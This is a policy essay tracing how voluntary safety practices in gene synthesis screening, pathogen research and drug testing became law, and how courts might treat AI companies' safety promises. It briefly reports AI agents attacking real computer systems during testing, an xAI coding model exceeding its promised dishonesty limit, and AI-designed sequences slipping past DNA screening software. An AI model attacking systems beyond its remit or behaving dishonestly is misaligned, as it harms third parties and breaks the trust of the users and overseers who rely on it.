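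Covid-19 turned an argument among specialists into a partisan one. Many Republicans came to believe the virus had escaped from the Wuhan laboratory and that the officials who oversaw gain-of-function research had an interest in denying it. Many scientists thought the virus had spread from animals and saw the new restrictions as punishment. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying the July policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Paul Berg had foreseen this kind of conflict. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the recombinant DNA settlement came "before an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", and that the same approach would probably fail once economic interests and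 moral conflicts were involved.

The reversals have also made the rules less credible. Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, and the White House ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect. Administrators who remember that have some reason to delay preparing for the next policy.

### Screening by DNA makers

Gene synthesis companies compete for customers, so they are a closer parallel to AI companies than university scientists are. A customer sends the sequence of chemical letters in a piece of DNA, and the company makes and ships the molecule. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins and follows up any worrying match. To screen a customer, it confirms who the buyer is and, if the sequence is worrying, that the buyer has a legitimate use for it.

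*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces gene synthesis screening to the early 2000s, when a few companies began checking orders voluntarily. In 2006, a Guardian journalist using an invented company name bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen with scientists' advice to be as harmless as possible. That summer, seven firms formed a consortium to harmonise their precautions and, they hoped, to shape the regulation they expected. A 2004 law against making smallpox had alarmed them because it defined the virus so broadly that filling an innocent order might have implicated them in a serious crime. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

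In 2009, the gene synthesis industry came close to adopting a weaker standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a prepared list instead, which would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more dangerous sequences. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two firms withdrew the idea within about two months.

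That November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol kept the human experts, who would decide whether to accept, investigate or reject suspicious orders. Members also agreed to screen every order and every customer and to keep their records for eight years. The episode fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since criticism helped get the stricter standard adopted. But the companies also knew that the government was working on its own guidance. HHS published a draft eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol.

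The final guidance, in October 2010, closely resembled the protocol and was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. It recommended that companies look for sequences from microbes and toxins that the law already controlled, so they didn't have to decide what was dangerous. Some in the industry thought it recommended less than they were already doing. Five years later, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies were following it.

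### The firms that do not screen

Screening costs money, but its main benefit, a lower risk of a disaster that could ruin the whole industry, also goes to companies that do not screen. Those companies can charge less and deliver faster. This free-rider problem puts each firm in much the same position as in the two-firm game. The temptation to skip screening has grown as screening has become a larger share of the total cost. The price of making DNA has dropped steadily, while the experts who follow up suspicious matches remain expensive.

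Free-riding also undermines the protection that other firms pay for. A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, so nine careful suppliers achieve little if the tenth is easy to find. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set goals for 2030 that take account of this. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and they want it to be hard for a would-be attacker to tell which of the rest might let an order through.

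Even firms that screen do so unevenly. In 2024, researchers reported that nearly all the companies they tested, including a dozen IGSC members, had filled orders that the researchers believed better screening would have stopped. The IGSC called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratories. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones remained inconsistent. Two nonprofit projects now offer free screening software, which should help small firms, though someone still has to investigate the matches.

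Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought among some biologists that considers screening requirements largely performative, because universities already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That argument is reasonable for most customers but weaker for a buyer outside any university, whom no biosafety committee supervises.

### From voluntary guidance to a purchasing rule

The Venter Institute's report also suggested a way to make free-riding less profitable. Federally funded scientists bought a large share of the synthetic DNA sold in the United States, so the government could require them to buy only from suppliers that screened. A company that refused to screen could still sell DNA, but it would lose many of its customers.

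The White House adopted this approach in 2024, after President Biden's executive order on AI had called for it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a requirement, due to start on 26 April 2025, that recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. But to qualify, a supplier only had to attest that it complied. Biden's order had told other agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, and they had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

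The May 2025 order on biological research then gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and until that November to produce a plan for extending screening beyond federally funded research. The government missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues found that scientists were unsure which rules applied in the meantime. Some thought HHS guidance from 2023 was still in effect, while others believed the 2024 framework had replaced it before being withdrawn.

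The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the main change is that a supplier's own assurance that it screens orders will no longer be enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening systems, and HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. The list will be convenient for honest buyers, but it may also make it easier to guess which companies do not screen, contrary to Sentinel Bio's aim.

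*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes how the policy will work. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a verified system. They must also check their customers and keep records for at least eight years, the period in the IGSC's original protocol. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get past their defences. A scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

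The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and according to the preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip it. NTI also points out that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on its budget.

### The UK, the EU and Congress

Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that covers much the same ground as the American rules. Unlike the American policy, it does not make public research money conditional on compliance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a much stronger rule, a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and customers. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the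 act in 2027. China has no national rule, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

Two American bills would cover the private market. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require all suppliers selling to US customers to screen orders and would back this with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI is already aiming for a combined version in the next Congress.

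In June 2026, executives of American DNA manufacturers, the companies that would be regulated, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Like DuPont with CFCs, the manufacturers could gain from a rule that raised their competitors' costs, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed rule could entrench the largest firms. The AI executives gave up little by supporting a rule that would mostly bind another industry, but it would also reduce the danger from any biological advice their own models might give.

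Foreign suppliers would have to comply with an American law to sell in the United States, which accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

### How binding are the two sets of rules?

The table applies the five tests of how binding a restraint is to the original voluntary measures and to the federal policies of 2026.

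| | Flu pause, 2012 | Research ban, July 2026 | IGSC protocol, 2009 | Screening policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | 39 researchers who signed | Scientists and institutions with federal life sciences money | Member companies | Federally funded buyers and, through them, their suppliers |
| What triggers it? | Planned work on one type of virus | A forecast of an experiment's results and their effects on society | A worrying sequence or customer | A match in a verified screening system, or a doubtful customer |
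| Who checks? | The researchers | The scientist and institution, then the funder and a federal review body | Each company | NIST tests suppliers and screening systems |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Grants, and up to five years' eligibility | Reputation | The same for buyers; unapproved suppliers lose federally funded customers |
| Who can withdraw it? | The researchers | The president | The members | The president |

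The two federal policies look similar in their penalties and in how easily they can be withdrawn, and both rely on federal funding for their force. They differ most in what triggers them. A screening system can compare an order with a list in seconds, and another system can check the result. But whether an experiment has "a substantial risk" of producing something dangerous is a matter of opinion, and two competent virologists may disagree even after a long review.

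Definitions have caused trouble in gene synthesis too. A draft of the 2024 framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated microbe, but after objections the final version covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Companies complained for years that the government would not give them an official list of what to screen for, and without one they screened in different ways. The 2026 policy makes NIST responsible for the list and for the method of deciding what belongs on it. Scientists can still dispute what NIST includes, but suppliers will know what they have to look for.

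A list can also go out of date. In October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers showed that AI design tools could produce harmful sequences that some screening software missed. The team helped develop a patch, and the patched software missed about 3% of them. Someone therefore has to keep testing and updating any list that a rule relies on, which is why NIST's budget matters.

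The people under each set of rules also have different incentives. The DNA manufacturers were already paying for screening and stood to gain if the law made others pay for it too. Virologists gain nothing comparable from a ban on their own experiments. They have usually accepted restrictions they expected to be short or narrow, and their professional bodies have opposed broader ones.

This difference helps to explain what happened after May 2025, when an executive order disrupted both sets of rules. For gain-of-function research, the order replaced a federal policy with a suspension and left scientists waiting for a new policy. Gene synthesis companies also lost a federal requirement, but IGSC members still had their own protocol, updated the previous September. The protocol did not depend on who was president, though it could not make other companies screen.

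A statute would give the federal rules more of that stability. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress should codify screening to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". A supplier that expects the rule to disappear after the next election has little reason to invest in meeting it. The group also wanted Congress to set up a process for revising technical details, such as the list of dangerous sequences, without passing a new law each time.

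## How did drug companies' testing and disclosure practices become law?

American rules on synthetic DNA and dangerous pathogens depend largely on presidential policy, but drug law has a firmer basis in a statute that Congress passed in 1938. The statute, though much amended, is still in force and bars companies from selling a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Some companies tested their drugs carefully before any law required it, and some later began to publish their trial results. In 2020, nine drug companies promised not to rush a vaccine.

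### The elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but it did not require companies to check whether a drug was poisonous before selling it. The better firms checked anyway, and several had research laboratories by the 1930s. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, had a council that examined new drugs, and the association's journal refused advertisements for products the council had not accepted. But a company could ignore the council and still sell to pharmacists.

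In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, that children would swallow willingly. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died after taking it, many of them children. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining supply, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons made. The FDA could seize the drug only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

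Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 law since 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled. The FDA's own history credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed and reshaping its drug provisions. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the FDA, which had mostly confiscated bad drugs, became increasingly involved in evaluating new ones.

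### Thalidomide and the trial rules of 1963

Under the 1938 Act, a drug was treated as approved if the FDA did not respond to the company's application. The law also did little to control how companies used a drug before applying. *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*, published by American Nurse, reports that they routinely sent new medicines to doctors to "try them out" on patients.

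In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company later withdrew its application. Americans then learned that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA identified 17 American children with birth defects linked to the drug.

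Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its high prices. His bill was in trouble until the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress dropped his price controls but kept his main new requirement, that companies prove their drugs work. President Kennedy signed the amendments that October. They also stopped drugs from being approved automatically after 60 days. The proof requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since the drug did help people sleep.

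Detailed rules for trials took effect on 7 February 1963. Before giving a new drug to people, a company had to send the FDA its animal results, its trial plan and the qualifications of the doctors involved, and the agency could stop a trial it considered unsafe. The rules divided testing into three phases, from small studies of dose and toxicity to large trials in patients, which was roughly the order careful companies and academic pharmacologists already followed. The 1962 amendments had made "adequate and well-controlled investigations" the minimum for every company. That standard also came from academic medicine, where researchers had increasingly compared treated patients with a control group since a British trial of a tuberculosis drug in the late 1940s.

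### Did disaster do the work?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows crises, and it examines the 1938 Act as a test case. The timing of both laws supports the idea. Responsible companies had set a good example for years, but this had not persuaded Congress to make the others follow it. Congress then acted within about eight months of the elixir deaths, and less than three months after the thalidomide story broke.

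Many drug disasters have not changed the law. In the early 1950s, doctors found that chloramphenicol, a widely used antibiotic, occasionally destroyed patients' bone marrow and killed them. The FDA required a warning, but Congress did not amend the statute. The size of a disaster also does not explain how quickly lawmakers respond. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in West Germany, but the country did not require companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until it passed a law in 1976. The United States had far fewer victims but acted sooner, with a bill already before Congress.

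FDA officials also wanted more power. A Reason Foundation review of *Reputation and Power*, political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, notes that the book carefully documents how the agency used opportunities to expand its influence. The disasters determined when Congress acted and, in 1938, made the law stronger, but most of the content came from existing bills and methods. If Congress had started from nothing in October 1937, the outcry might have faded before anyone had agreed on a text.

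Britain relied more on voluntary cooperation at first. In 1964, a new Committee on Safety of Drugs began to review medicines without any legal powers. Industry trade associations had promised that their members would not test or sell a new drug against its advice, and on the whole the companies complied. The Medicines Act of 1968 then replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences. The voluntary promise did lead to law, but it took the thalidomide disaster to bring it about, and the companies had agreed to let an official body judge each drug.

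This suggests that an AI company's good safety practice can matter even if rivals refuse to copy it at first. The practice may go unused until an accident makes lawmakers look for something to require, and they may then adopt it if someone has already turned it into workable legal text.

### The lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline

The 1962 amendments required companies to show their evidence to the FDA but not to doctors, so a company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favorable ones. In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over its antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine). The suit alleged that GSK had concealed trials in which the drug worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents, and in some cases appeared more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. It was reportedly the first suit to argue that suppressing negative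 results was illegal, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*. The evidence included a leaked company memo, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported.

GSK told CBS News that it had already disclosed the data in letters to doctors, at meetings and on posters, and that it was settling to avoid a long and expensive case. The $2.5 million it paid was trivial for a company of its size, and the other terms of the settlement, agreed that August, mattered more. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*, GSK had to post summaries of all trials completed since the merger that created it on 27 December 2000, and of older trials likely to affect a doctor's judgement. It had to publish results for new drugs within ten months of their first sale and advertise the register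 in medical journals. Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research* noted that these terms went further than the position of the industry's trade association.

GSK had announced a register in June, the month Spitzer sued, so the settlement made a voluntary plan enforceable. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, called GSK's register the industry's first comprehensive one. But the order bound only GSK, for ten years, and it set no judicial precedent because the case never reached judgment. British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had withheld safety information about the same drug, but decided in 2008 that they could not win because the law at the time was too weak.

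### The journals close their doors

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) extended the practice to other companies by announcing that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public register. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined, and older trials by 13 September 2005.

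Companies had to register a trial before anyone knew how it would turn out, so outsiders could see that results were missing if a company later withheld them. The editors could enforce the rule without going to court, by rejecting papers on unregistered trials. Companies wanted their successes in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which doctors read and trusted. By acting together, the leading journals made it harder for a company to take an unregistered trial to a rival journal.

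Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 that October, according to Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran it. Some companies had filled in the forms without naming the drug, so in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) the journal editors set out what a proper entry had to contain. The industry's trade association also planned to open its own trials database in October 2004, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004).

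The journals could not make anyone publish results, and they had no power over a company that did not want to publish in them. AI has no close equivalent to these journals, because a developer can announce a model and describe its safety tests on its own website.

### The 2007 statute and its compliance record

In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of another GSK drug, the diabetes treatment Avandia, and reported a higher risk of heart attacks. They had found many of the trials in GSK's register. Later evidence made the risk look smaller, but the scandal helped supporters of disclosure. That September, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required sponsors (the companies, universities or individuals responsible for trials) to register most trials of drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage. Many sponsors also had to post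 results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

Sponsors then disagreed about which trials the law covered. HHS, the federal health department, did not settle the question until its Final Rule took effect in January 2017. Results from the first trials under the new rule were due a year later.

The first thorough check was DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in *The Lancet* in 2020. It identified 4,209 trials that should have reported results by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time, and had submitted none for the other 1,523. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of universities of meeting the deadline. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time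 rate, at 31.4%. The overall share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily with a law that was more than 18 years old. In April, it reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law still had no results. That is somewhat lower than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study, though the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trials.

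The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay. But the agency rarely issues a formal notice of noncompliance. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In July, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list showed no fines against any of the eight. The agency sent two more formal notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). When campaigners petitioned the FDA to impose fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused their other requests, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

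Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most failures have more mundane causes, such as missed deadlines and staff who leave. If so, reminders should help. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) sent letters to 39 poor performers. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports an average rise in compliance of 2.17% in about three months. The gain is small, and without a comparison group UAEM cannot show that its letters caused it.

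The European Medicines Agency sends automatic reminders and publishes quarterly figures on missing results. Its September 2026 report showed that results were missing for under 10% of the trials due to have reported them (Bruckner 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). But regulators do not seem to check whether the results documents contain everything the law requires, and a study publicised in May 2026 found half of trials in breach.

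Even a badly enforced law may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' overdue trials, almost none of which were covered by the American law, had no results on the American register in October 2020. DeVito and colleagues' figure for trials the law did cover was 36%. The comparison is only suggestive, because many of the universities' trials were probably of a different kind and some of the results may have appeared in journals.

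Compliance was much better among trials that companies needed for FDA approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs from 2005 to 2014. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished or been published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, that was true of only one in six. The numbers are small, and the journals' policy had changed over the same period. But these sponsors had a strong incentive to comply. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some applicants for approval must certify that they have met the reporting rules, and companies don't want to give the FDA a reason to hesitate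 over a drug that is about to earn them money.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, published a joint pledge. They promised to ask for approval or emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval. They also promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first and to maintain scientific and ethical standards.

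President Trump was suggesting at the time that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and had accused people at the FDA of delaying trials to hurt him. In late August, the agency's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had apologised for overstating the benefits of a Covid treatment. He had also said the FDA might authorise a vaccine before Phase 3 trials were complete. In a September poll by the health research organisation KFF, 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would lead the agency to approve a vaccine too soon. The companies had a commercial reason to reassure them, since a vaccine people distrusted would be hard to sell.

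Four weeks after the pledge, on 6 October, the FDA issued guidance on emergency authorisation. It asked that at least half the participants in a trial be followed for at least two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The White House had held up the guidance for about two weeks, and Trump had called the plan political. The FDA bypassed the delay by including the two-month standard in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day.

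The pledge probably did not shape what the guidance required. The pledge set no length of follow-up and left the details to regulators, so the companies were promising to meet a standard that the FDA would write. The agency had already said in its June guidance that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and its staff were advising each manufacturer on its trials.

The pledge may still have made the guidance harder to block. The FDA can't authorise a vaccine that nobody has submitted, so a joint refusal to apply early weakened any plan to rush one through. A biotechnology trade association also wrote to the health secretary on 1 October, asking the government to release the guidance. That letter is better evidence of the industry's influence than the pledge, because it directly addressed the dispute over the guidance. The FDA's decision to publish the standard in its meeting papers probably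 mattered more than either.

The guidance may have delayed Pfizer's application for authorisation by about eleven days. On 9 November, the company announced that its Phase 3 trial had shown the vaccine to be highly effective, and the pledge alone could have allowed it to apply then. It applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data recommended in the guidance. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but Pfizer followed it because the agency that wrote it would decide on the application.

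### What a licensing agency supplies

The FDA's greatest advantage is that it decides before a product goes on sale. Every month of delay costs the company money, so the company has to satisfy the agency. Since 1962, a company has not been able to start selling a drug just because the agency has not objected. Much of the FDA's leverage disappears after approval. It lets some companies complete studies of safety or effectiveness once a product is on the market, and Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of these studies are late. An AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval, though some licensing proposals would change this.

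Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but it harmed American children while it was being tested there. Requiring approval before sale would not have been enough to prevent this, so the 1963 rules covered drug testing too. The AI agents that attacked real computer systems in the summer of 2026 also did so during tests, so a licensing rule that applied only to public release would not have covered them.

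Drug companies must also give the FDA their data, including the results of unfavourable trials, and FDA inspectors can check the reports against hospital records. The agency can read trade secrets without publishing them. METR also saw confidential evidence when it assessed Anthropic in October 2026, but it did so at the company's invitation. If METR had found the evidence alarming, it could have said so in general terms, but it had no power to stop the company.

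The data would be of little use without people who could judge it. Kelsey was a doctor who also had a degree in pharmacology, and as a student in 1937 she had helped show that the solvent in the elixir was the poison. She could see that much of what Richardson-Merrell had sent her was closer to testimonial than to evidence. An AI agency would have to compete for such people with companies that pay far more. It would also lack a test as widely accepted as the controlled trial, which gives drug reviewers and companies some common ground when they disagree.

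The FDA's standards can still weaken while the statute stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of supporting studies had fallen steadily. From 2017 onwards, the most common number was one. Patients may get new treatments sooner, but doctors have less evidence that they are safe and effective.

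## Can courts turn a company's own safety practice into a legal duty?

Unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a medicine, an AI company in the United States is more likely to face legal scrutiny after it releases a product, when someone sues and a judge has to decide how careful the company should have been. The judge can do this without a new statute, because existing rules on negligence and fraud apply to AI developers much as they do to other businesses. Under several of these rules, a company's own safety practice can count as evidence for or against the company.

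### Custom and reasonable care

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, although only one tug company equipped its tugs with receivers. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care usually means common practice. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. He thought that one company's practice was enough to call the others "too slack".

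Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a careless AI company cannot escape liability merely by showing that its rivals were careless too. The case also means that one firm's restraint can count against the others, because it shows that a precaution is feasible. After Anthropic's November delay, a rival could hardly tell a jury that no frontier developer can postpone a training run to improve its security. But the delay does little to show whether postponing the run would have prevented the harm, because Anthropic gave no measure of the security it was waiting for. Jurors may also be swayed if every other developer carried on, since industry custom remains good, though not conclusive, evidence of reasonable care.

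Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand wrote that a precaution is owed if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the formula should use the reduction in *P* instead of *P* itself.

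Suppose a delay would cost a developer $300 million and might prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. If the delay cuts the probability of the accident by 0.5 percentage points, it saves an expected $500 million (0.005 × $100 billion), and the developer has a duty to delay. If the cut is only 0.1 points, the expected saving is $100 million and the developer has no duty to delay. The break-even point is a cut of 0.3 points.

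Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster to a tenth of a percentage point. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and rarely ask them to do this calculation. The formula still helps show what the two sides would argue about. If a rival had delayed at little cost, that would undermine the defendant's claim that delay was too expensive. A chief executive who had publicly put the risk of catastrophe at several per cent would find it hard to argue in court that *P* was tiny.

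### Promises that others rely on

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create. But someone who volunteers to protect them may have to do it carefully. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

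Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* sets out a version of this rule. (The Restatements are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. They are not law, but courts often adopt them.) The section covers someone who undertakes a service for another person and should recognise that third parties need it for their protection. A provider who performs the service carelessly may be liable for physical harm to a third party if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party, or if somebody relied on the service.

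This rule is hard to apply to an AI company's safety framework. A developer that tests its own model is not obviously providing a service to anyone else, and a hospital hit by a cyberattack has probably never read the framework, let alone relied on it. The rule fits outside evaluators better. If METR agreed to test a model for Anthropic and did so carelessly, an injured third party might argue that METR was liable. A small nonprofit could not pay for much of the harm, and such claims might discourage others from evaluating models.

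The lighthouse case also suggests that a voluntary duty can be ended by giving notice, since the Coast Guard could have closed the light if it had told sailors. By the same reasoning, Anthropic was probably free to withdraw its pause promise, as it did in February 2026, because it published the new policy and explained the change. Its legal position would have been weaker if it had dropped the promise secretly and let people keep relying on it. So the rule discourages a company from silently abandoning a safety practice but does little to make it keep one.

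### False claims about safety

A company that describes its precautions falsely may break the law even if nobody is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has brought cases for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. States have similar laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist challenged Nike's statements in press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial even though they dealt with a matter of public debate, so the state's laws against false advertising could apply.

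Courts could treat a safety framework the same way. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit on dishonesty xAI had promised, a prosecutor could have argued that the promise misled customers, and a court could have settled whether the limit covered coding models. But a deception case requires a fairly definite claim, and "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a judge to call false.

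Investors can also sue for securities fraud. They must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to the value of its shares, and that they lost money as a result. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, shareholders sued because the company had boasted of its safety record while inspectors were repeatedly citing it for violations. The case settled for $265 million. Investors don't need to prove that a company meant to mislead them if the statement was in the document it files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed such a document in 2026 and OpenAI was planning its own share sale, so investor lawsuits may become one of the stronger checks on what either company tells the public about safety.

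Here too, careful wording can help a company avoid liability. In 2017, a federal appeals court threw out a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors when its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics. The court considered the code aspirational, a statement of what the company hoped its staff would do. Anthropic's description of its scaling policy as a "living document" is honest, but it would also help the company defend itself against a similar claim.

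### Reasons to write less down

Courts disagree about how to treat a company's internal rules. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that jurors may treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. Indiana's Supreme Court was more wary in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands, and that the law should not discourage this by making the company's choice its legal minimum.

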